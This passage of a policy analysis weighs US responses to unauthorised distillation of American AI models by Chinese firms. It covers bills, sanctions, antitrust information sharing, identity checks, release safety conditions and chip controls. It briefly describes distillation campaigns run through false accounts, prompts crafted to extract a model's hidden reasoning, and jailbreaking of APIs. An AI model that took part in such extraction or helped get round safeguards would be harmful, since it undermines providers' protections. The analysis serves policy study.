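| A Chinese company buys transcripts of other people's chats | Unclear, because the buyer sends no queries | Unclear |
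| A Chinese shop uses a false account to answer customers' emails | No | Not for the shop, but possibly for the reseller |
| A Chinese company distils OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b | No, because the weights are public | No |

Musk testified that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. If that broke OpenAI's terms, xAI also conducted a model extraction attack by this definition, but it couldn't face these sanctions because it is American.

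The bill has a separate category for resellers, called "fraudulent account network providers", which covers foreign businesses that knowingly supply accounts to entities of concern to help them get around a provider's location limits. The government wouldn't need to show that anyone used those accounts for distillation. Huizenga included an exception for services that only help people in countries such as China reach the internet for free expression, which should protect most VPNs.

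### The bill's sanctions

If the bill became law, the State Department would have 180 days to determine, with other agencies, who had conducted attacks or supplied accounts and whether foreign governments had helped. It would also have to study the attacks' economic and security consequences and the strengths and weaknesses of detection methods. The Commerce Department would report the findings to Congress.

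The State Department would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those it held responsible for attacks in the past year. The bill sets no standard of proof for the list. It also bars the department from disclosing an AI company's confidential information without permission, so outsiders might be unable to check the evidence.

The president could freeze the American property of listed companies under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and prohibit Americans from dealing with it. This would severely penalize Alibaba, but a start-up with no American assets would lose mainly its American customers and suppliers.

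A committee of officials would also have 210 days from the law's enactment to vote on adding companies to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. In the bill as introduced, this vote covers only attacks that occur after the State Department finishes its assessment. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the vote would cover about 30 days of conduct. It would not cover any of the campaigns that American companies have reported so far, though the president could still freeze the distillers' property because of those campaigns.

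The government already has part of this power. The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting against American national security or foreign policy interests. Since 2023, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act has also required the president to sanction foreigners responsible for significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. That law requires the government to show that the distiller took a trade secret, which is hard when the distiller took only a model's ordinary answers, and H.R. 8283 removes that obstacle.

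The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost, predicted in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would affect "very few additional people and entities". It expected that carrying out the bill would take five more full-time staff and cost $35 million by 2031.

### Has the House passed it?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 on 22 April, according to the Congressional Budget Office, and PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reported that the vote was unanimous. The committee's approval may be why some accounts say the House itself has passed the bill. The committee also passed a bill to restrict sales of chip-making equipment and another to reward people who report export violations alongside H.R. 8283, according to the House Select Committee on China's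 *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*.

In June, Huizenga tried to attach the whole bill to a larger one through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The bill evidently hadn't become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the federal government to pass it. Hansen describes distillation itself as something companies do with false accounts, but the bill recognises authorised distillation as legitimate research.

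The bill will lapse unless both the House and the Senate pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress, but it would then need to pass both chambers, even if the House had already approved the old version.

### Other bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act, has almost the same long title as the House bill and draws on the same sanctions and export-control laws. Senator Bill Hagerty introduced it on 5 August with fellow Republican Tim Scott and Democrats Andy Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto. It went to the Banking Committee, which Scott chairs. The committee's leaders had received Anthropic's letter about Alibaba eight weeks earlier.

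The BLADE Act's sponsors want to deter foreigners from "stealing the proprietary capabilities" of American companies, according to the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026). That phrase implies that a company owns what its model can do, but American intellectual property law mostly doesn't recognise such ownership.

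In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have NIST, the standards agency, write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the sharing common among open-weight developers. If Congress passed both this bill and H.R. 8283, the government could end up with two definitions of a distillation attack.

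Harrigan told Johnson that China may be choosing to stay six to 12 months behind, copying American models for 5% to 10% of the cost until American companies falter. Chinese companies save money by distilling, but a shortage of advanced chips explains their lower spending at least as well as a plan to stay behind.

### Can companies legally share what they know?

AI companies could catch more distillers by comparing their records, but working together carries an antitrust risk. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to refuse any customer that one of them had banned. A distiller banned by one could no longer move to another, but a company banned by mistake would lose access to all three and might sue them for an illegal boycott.

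The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they exchange information about cyber threats. It fits distillation poorly because its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service. Using stolen API keys would probably count as a threat, but distilling through a legitimate consumer account probably wouldn't. The law lapsed during the government shutdown in October 2025. Congress later revived it, but its protections were due to end on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended them again.

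Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July. It would exempt AI companies from antitrust law when they share information in good faith and only to prevent, investigate or reduce an AI security risk (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026).

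The exemption would also let companies agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). Companies would have to give written notice before using the exemption. It isn't obvious whether it would cover jointly banning a customer.

The main federal measures and proposals are:

| Measure | What it does about distillation | Penalties for distillers | Latest recorded step |
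|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Has agencies share information and help companies detect campaigns | None | Issued 23 April |
| NSPM-11 | Has security agencies form partnerships with AI companies | None | Issued in June |
| H.R. 8283 | Requires an assessment and a public list of attackers | Frozen property, possible Entity List additions | House committee approval on 22 April |
| Banks and Schiff's bill | Gives companies an antitrust exemption | None | Introduced in July |
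| BLADE Act | Targets the same kind of extraction as H.R. 8283 | Draws on the same sanctions law | Sent to Senate committee on 5 August |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Has NIST write voluntary guidance | None | Announced 22 October |

### Trade restrictions already in force

Companies on the Entity List can't receive most American goods, software or technology unless the supplier gets a licence, which Commerce usually refuses. At least two of the companies Anthropic accuses are already on the list for other reasons. Commerce added SenseTime in 2019 for allegedly helping to surveil Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and Zhipu in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's military.

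The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have added any company to the Entity List for distillation. In November, Hansen was still calling for it to list the Chinese companies involved.

Zhipu had been on the Commerce Department's Entity List for about 17 months when, by Anthropic's account, it ran a distillation campaign against Claude in June and July 2026. Being on the list makes it harder to buy American chips, but Commerce hasn't traditionally treated using software over the internet as an export, so the listing did little to stop Zhipu from sending prompts to Claude. Anthropic's own ban on Chinese customers was the more direct barrier.

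The rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres outside China. It may delay Chinese models more than anything the government has done about distillation, but it also applies to Chinese companies that have never used an American model.

The Commerce Department has also restricted access to a model directly. Its export controls kept Claude Fable 5 offline in June, which stopped anyone from distilling the model but also blocked every other use of it.

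### China's response

In April, China called the American claims groundless, PBS News reported. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described NSTM-4 as part of a new round of technology controls and argued that the coordination between American companies and officials shows unease about China's progress, especially with open-source models.

The documents that Reuters found show that China's government encourages distillation in general. In July, Chinese officials defended the technique publicly and in private talks with American officials in Chengdu. Beijing threatened countermeasures in September, the same month that American security agencies accused six Chinese companies by name.

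The American and Chinese governments disagree about whether Chinese companies used false accounts and whether American companies should be able to exclude Chinese customers. Chinese officials also defend distillation as a general practice, which American officials mostly don't object to.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act could make some distillation public. It requires any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training data, even if the company gives the model away. Under the European Commission's template, the summary must name any AI models that produced synthetic training data, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would have to name Claude.

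The rule doesn't forbid unauthorised distillation. But a company that distilled Claude through false accounts and then released its model in Europe would have to either admit using Claude or break European law by publishing an incomplete summary. Regulators would still need evidence of the omission.

Britain has contributed mainly by testing how well Chinese models can hack, whether or not their developers distilled anything. In NSPM-11, Trump told the State Department to develop a strategy for working with allies on threats from foreign AI, and H.R. 8283 would require a diplomatic plan specifically for model extraction. Allies might support action against Chinese resellers but object to the bill's wider definition, under which their own start-ups could face American sanctions for breaking an American company's terms.

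## Which measures fit which harms?

Measures against false accounts and unsafe releases fit the harms better than a rule against distillation itself. Suppose one company breaks a rival's terms by training a model on its answers, but gives the model strong safeguards. Another trains a model without using anyone else's outputs, then publishes the weights, and the model will help anyone break into a hospital's computers. A rule against unauthorised distillation would cover the first company but not the second, which is the only one that a rule against releasing dangerous models would cover.

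The first company still did wrong by breaking its contract, and it also lied if it used false accounts, but punishing it does not protect the hospital.

Suppose ten companies each release a powerful model. Four of them distilled a rival's model without permission, and three of those four companies' models are dangerous. Two of the other six models are also dangerous. A perfectly enforced ban on unauthorised distillation would catch one company whose model is safe and miss two whose models are dangerous. It might not stop the developers of the three dangerous distilled models, because they could train without the rival's outputs. If two of them released equally dangerous models a few months later, the ban would have prevented one of the five dangerous models and delayed two.

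### Three tests

Any proposed measure raises three questions:

1. How much would it reduce the harm?
2. Would it catch distillation that does no harm?
3. Would it miss the same harm from other sources?

A measure can fail the third test and still be worth having, because it can reduce the harm from one source even if other sources remain. But a government that bans one source may wrongly believe it has dealt with the whole harm.

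The table below applies the first test to seven measures the United States could take. The ratings are rough judgements that account for American law's limited reach over Chinese companies.

| Measure | Fraudulent access | Lost safeguards | Spread of dangerous abilities | Lost returns | Weaker export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing with antitrust protection | Large effect | Small | Small | Some | Some |
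| Identity checks | Some | Small | Small | Some | Some |
| CFAA prosecution | Some | Small | Small | Small | Small |
| Sanctions | Some | Small | Small | Some | Some |
| Property right in outputs | Small | Small | Small | Some | Small |
| Safety conditions on release | None | Large for American models, small for Chinese ones | Large for American models, small for Chinese ones | Small | None |
| Chip controls | None | None | Some | Some | Large |

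The other two tests concern what each measure would wrongly catch or miss:

| Measure | Harmless distillation it might catch | The same harm it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing with antitrust protection | An honest start-up that one company wrongly reports | Fraud through providers that don't take part |
| Identity checks | None, though honest customers have to prove who they are | Access through bought or borrowed identities |
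| CFAA prosecution | Little, if it covers only people who evade a ban | Offenders whom American courts can't reach |
| Sanctions | Depends on how the law defines an attack | Dangerous models whose developers didn't distil |
| Property right in outputs | Much of what universities and start-ups do | False accounts used for anything except training |
| Safety conditions on release | None, unless the conditions are too expensive for small developers | Models released from countries without such conditions |
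| Chip controls | None directly, but they slow Chinese companies that never distil | Models trained on smuggled or Chinese-made chips |

### Sharing information about false accounts

Sokhansanj argues that policymakers should first decide which problem they want to solve. If the problem is illegitimate access, he wants the government to help companies identify false accounts and proxy networks and tell each other about them. Even people who want much tougher measures support this one.

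By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging some information about distillation attempts, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). Antitrust law is the main obstacle to doing more. In 2014 the American antitrust authorities said that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break antitrust law. But they made an exception for information that could reveal business details or affect prices, as FDD (2026) points out, and records of heavy users can do both. An article on antitrust in Just Security says that company lawyers can't confidently let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies, and that small start-ups can least afford the legal work.

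The bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would protect this sort of sharing, within limits. Companies would have to prove that the protection applied to them, according to a one-page summary from Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The summary lists boycotts alongside price-fixing and monopolisation, apparently as conduct that would stay illegal. Anthropic could then tell OpenAI that an account looked fraudulent, but OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether to close a matching one.

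That is a sensible limit. Felstead (2025) looks for ways to let AI companies cooperate on safety, but also examines the risk that they would restrict output or divide up the market. A joint blacklist would be especially dangerous for a start-up that competes with every company whose models it depends on.

CNAS proposes a way for companies to compare suspicious requests without revealing them. Each company would turn a prompt into a hash, a short code calculated from the text, and upload it to a shared database. If two companies uploaded the same hash, they would know that the same campaign had probably targeted them both, without showing each other their customers' prompts. Internet companies already do this with terrorist content. Prompts are harder to match because changing a single letter completely changes an ordinary hash. The database would need hashes that stay similar when the prompts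 are similar, and these reveal a little more about the text.

Cloud companies would have to take part too. Amazon promises people who use Claude through its cloud service that it won't share their prompts or Claude's answers with Anthropic. CNAS warns that such promises may prevent Anthropic from noticing a distillation campaign there.

### Checking identities

Wildeford and Bearman recommend light identity checks for API customers, especially those who buy a lot. This would spare most students and hobbyists, but a distiller can stay below any volume limit by spreading requests across more accounts. The accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba in June averaged only about 1,150 exchanges each over six weeks, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

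Providers therefore also need to find links between accounts. OpenAI bans whole networks at once, sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). Bans on that scale suggest that OpenAI is good at finding false accounts, but also that distillers can replace them cheaply. Identity checks make each replacement more expensive.

### Prosecuting and suing resellers

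Sokhansanj considers the CFAA a more promising basis for legal action than intellectual property law. The CFAA fits the false accounts better than the prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated their interactions with the model to extract reasoning that OpenAI had hidden, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. A prosecutor could more easily show that someone had returned under a false name after a ban than that a cleverly worded prompt was hacking.

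Resellers are good targets because their business depends on false accounts, whatever their customers do with the answers. CNAS reports that the biggest seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites has made more than 50,000 sales, and that a reseller called CloseAI lists the cost of bans as an ordinary expense. Wildeford and Bearman want AI companies to sue resellers.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. People used the service to make non-consensual deepfake images. The named defendants lived in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. A company can evidently identify some resellers, but it may need help from courts and police in several countries to stop them. CNAS therefore also recommends diplomatic pressure and police cooperation, particularly in Hong Kong and Singapore, where it thinks much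 of the resellers' equipment is located.

Even successful cases would do little about dangerous models, because a distiller may have finished training long before a court rules.

### Deterring distillers with sanctions

Many people in the industry want stronger deterrence because a banned distiller can buy another account. 新智元 reports that OpenAI has called on Congress to pass legislation and tighten export controls. IAPS considers the present penalties trivial. It wants the government to consider putting the Chinese companies on the Entity List and to assess whether it could use sanctions for trade secret theft. It also wants NIST to explore minimum defensive standards, mainly to help smaller providers and resellers that lack the expertise to detect distillation.

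The argument about penalties is easy to put into numbers. Distilling pays if

benefit > chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty

Suppose a company would gain $100 million by distilling Claude, with a 5% chance of a penalty that would cost it $500 million. The expected penalty is $25 million, so distilling pays. If better detection doubled the chance and tougher sanctions doubled the cost, the expected penalty would be $100 million and distilling would no longer pay. Sanctions therefore work better when companies also share information to detect distillation.

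But a penalty deters a company only if it would leave the company worse off. Zhipu was already on the Entity List when it allegedly distilled Claude, so the threat of being listed could not have deterred it. Maldonado also warns in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* that companies with state backing might accept sanctions as a normal part of doing business.

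Imposing sanctions in stages partly solves this problem. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recommends first adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. If they kept distilling American models, the government would stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and freeze the assets of the individuals and resellers involved. It would freeze the companies' own assets only as a last resort. At every stage, it would tell them what they had to do to end the pressure.

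CNAS would freeze resellers' assets first, while barring American companies from selling AI services to the Chinese developers. Starting with resellers is the better plan, because the government can prove that a business sold false accounts without having to find out what anyone trained on the answers.

Any sanctions on China's leading AI companies could provoke retaliation. According to Just Security, Beijing's most powerful response would be to restrict exports of critical minerals, because the United States has almost no domestic capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Such restrictions could cost American industry far more than AI companies lose to distillation.

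Sanctions can also catch harmless distillers if "adversarial distillation" is defined too broadly. CNAS limits the term to large-scale extraction through unauthorised access for a foreign adversary or a company under that adversary's jurisdiction. A French start-up that openly trained a model on Claude's answers would fall outside that definition, but Anthropic could still sue it for breach of contract.

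### A property right in outputs

If developers owned their models' outputs, they could sue anyone who trained on them without permission, including someone who had bought transcripts and never accepted the developer's terms. This would close a gap in contract law, but lawmakers would have to decide how far this ownership right extended.

Thinking Machines, an American company, did the main training of its Inkling model independently but began the fine-tuning with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Kimi is open-weight, so Thinking Machines could do this lawfully. But if Kimi learned from Claude, as Anthropic says, Inkling may have learned something from Claude indirectly. A property right that passed from model to model could make Thinking Machines liable for what Moonshot did, but if the right stopped at Kimi, anyone could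 avoid the law by using an open model as an intermediary.

Many other developers could face the same question. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes distillation as widely used in the later stages of training this year's frontier models.

The investment company Sequoia also points out that Western developers are allowed to train on the outputs of Chinese open models but not on those of GPT or Claude. American companies could allow it too, without a new law, by selling licences to distil their models. A start-up that wanted 100,000 worked solutions could then buy both the solutions and permission to train on them. CNAS notes that OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, already lets customers restrict their choice to models whose developers permit distillation.

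One proposal shared by IAPS and by Wildeford and Bearman could lead to a new property right, though neither asks for one. Both suggest using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which punishes trade secret theft, and both admit that treating a mass of model outputs as a trade secret would be a novel interpretation. Sokhansanj warns that if the government adopted that interpretation against Chinese companies, it would eventually spread to private lawsuits. Just Security advises against starting with this law, because other sanctions would achieve much the same effect with a stronger legal basis.

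### Safety conditions on powerful models

Some proposals in Congress would target dangerous models whether or not their developers used distillation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

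Before a company released a powerful model, a regulator could test how well it could hack and how easily people could get round its safeguards. A model that was good at hacking and had weak safeguards would need better protection or a more limited release. If the model's weights were to be open, the regulator would have to assume that users would remove many of its refusals.

Requiring safeguards would address the concern that the AI companies put first. In October, Anthropic gave two reasons for worrying about distillation, and the first was that companies release highly capable models without safeguards to match. The first part of OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, is headed "Why distillation is a safety issue". If missing safeguards are the problem, a rule should require them, and it should apply to Anthropic and OpenAI too.

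The biggest weakness of American release conditions is that they don't bind Zhipu or Moonshot, which can publish their weights in China. The United States could stop American cloud companies from offering an unsafe Chinese model, but a criminal could still download it. To prevent that, China would have to adopt similar conditions. Beijing might find this easier to accept than a rule against distillation, because it could agree to test powerful models without admitting that its companies had copied American ones.

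A weak rule could also make American models less safe. Wildeford and Bearman point out that several AI companies decide whether to release a model based on how much risk it would add to what is already available. Suppose a company may release a model that scores up to 5 points higher on a hacking test than the best model attackers can already get. If the best available model scores 70, the company has to hold back one that scores 80. Once a Chinese company releases a distilled model that scores 78, the American company can release its model.

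A fixed limit would avoid this, but it would keep some American models off the market while people could freely download equally dangerous Chinese ones.

Advocates of open models worry about both release conditions and rules against distillation. In Interconnects, Lambert writes that no bill will literally ban open models, but that legal uncertainty and difficult paperwork could drive out small contributors. He particularly fears that the US could effectively ban Chinese open-weight models because their developers abused American APIs. Universities and small companies would then lose the models they build on, and he thinks good American replacements would take at least six months.

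Lambert wants to stop Chinese companies from hacking and jailbreaking American APIs, but he thinks the response is too broad. In October, after a run of serious software vulnerabilities, he published a post called *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* A release rule could address his worries about both overbroad policy and cyber risks if it applied only to models with strong hacking or biological skills. It would then exempt a university that distilled a small model to convert PDF files.

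### Chip controls

Chip controls are the most direct way to offset whatever computing power distillation saves. CNAS wants to strengthen them because Chinese companies need chips to train on distilled answers and to run the resulting models. The controls also slow research unrelated to distillation. Epoch AI observes that many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of computing power.

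Chip controls are powerful but indiscriminate. They slow Chinese companies that have never used Claude as well as those that distil it through false accounts, and they don't require either group to make its models safe. People who want to preserve the American lead may accept this, but preserving that lead is no reason for anyone else to support the controls.

### The best case for a rule against distillation

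The best case for a rule against distillation resembles the case for speed limits. Most people who drive a little too fast hurt nobody, but police can measure speed much more easily than danger, and drivers know exactly what to do. A ban on training a model on a rival's outputs without permission would also be simple. It would apply before a dangerous model existed, and no one would have to prove what harm the model had done.

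Benjamin Jensen, of the think tank CSIS, similarly recommended in testimony in May 2025 that Congress make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms, according to Just Security.

Harm from distillation is hard to prove. Nobody can say how much of GLM-5.3's hacking skill came from American models, or how many customers Anthropic lost because a rival distilled Claude. If the government had to prove either before acting, it might never act.

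But distillation is a much worse guide to danger than speed is, as the difference between Zhipu's and DeepSeek's safeguards shows. It is also harder to measure, because Anthropic can record the questions it receives but can't see what a rival does with the answers. False accounts are easier to prove than training, and a release rule doesn't require proof of training at all. CAISI and Britain's AISI measured how well Kimi K3 could hack without needing to know what Moonshot had trained it on.

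The rule wouldn't be simple either. Lawmakers would have to decide cases like Inkling and protect researchers who send a model thousands of questions to measure its abilities. Maldonado worries that a badly written law could make this kind of benchmarking a crime.

Identity checks work earlier than a ban on training, because they can stop a distiller before it has any data. A ban might also deter the wrong companies. Lambert expects Chinese companies to keep distilling even if the United States penalises it. He compares this to their training of image and video models on copyrighted material, which American companies didn't dare to do. Maldonado also fears that American developers would give up a useful technique while foreign ones used it freely.

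The case for a rule against distillation is strongest when the harm is lost returns, because safety tests don't address lost sales and measures against fraud don't stop a rival that distils under its own name. If open distillation became so common that companies stopped investing in frontier models, the rule would address the problem directly. That hasn't happened so far, and a developer can already close such a rival's account, sue it or sell it a licence.

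### Act now or study first?

Sokhansanj wants CAISI to investigate distillation before the government adopts stronger measures. The agency would study how distillation affects safeguards, whether it materially improves dangerous abilities, and which kinds of access matter most. He says stronger measures could be justified if the study found a serious risk.

CNAS replies that policymakers "cannot wait for complete information to act", and IAPS recommends precautions whatever effect distillation has now. Their concern is reasonable, because Chinese models are only months behind and a good study could take that long. But Sokhansanj wouldn't delay information sharing or CFAA cases, so the disagreement is mainly about sanctions and new legal rights. Wildeford and Bearman, who support sanctions, agree that the response may need to change as people learn more about the threat.

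A good precaution does little harm if the danger turns out to be small, and is easy to undo. Congress can give an antitrust exemption an end date, but a property right would be much harder to abolish once companies relied on it in their businesses and lawsuits.

### Measures that work either way

Information sharing, identity checks and action against resellers make distillation slower and more expensive. They are worthwhile even if distillation matters little, because they also help to keep out banned hackers and people using stolen API keys. Companies can do much of this themselves. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that distillation was ultimately a technical problem (Semafor, *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, 2026).

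Safety conditions on powerful models also remain justified, because a model that can help someone attack a hospital is dangerous however it was trained. The case for chip controls doesn't depend on distillation either. If Chinese companies gain little from the outputs of American models, their own computing power matters even more.

Sanctions on the distillers themselves make sense only if distillation matters a great deal. Otherwise the United States would be risking its supply of rare earths to delay Chinese models by a few weeks. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that losing access permanently would be only a temporary setback and would hurt independent companies more than the big technology groups.

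Its writer, Kevin Xu, suggests that allowing some distillation could help the United States. In Lambert's summary, Chinese companies that rely on copying will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. That is possible, but companies such as DeepSeek, which the agencies say have distilled American models, have also developed strong training methods of their own.

A property right in model outputs is a poor choice whether distillation matters a little or a lot. If it matters little, the right would burden researchers and start-ups for almost no benefit. If it matters a lot, the right would be hard to enforce, because the worst offenders would be Chinese companies that American courts can barely reach.
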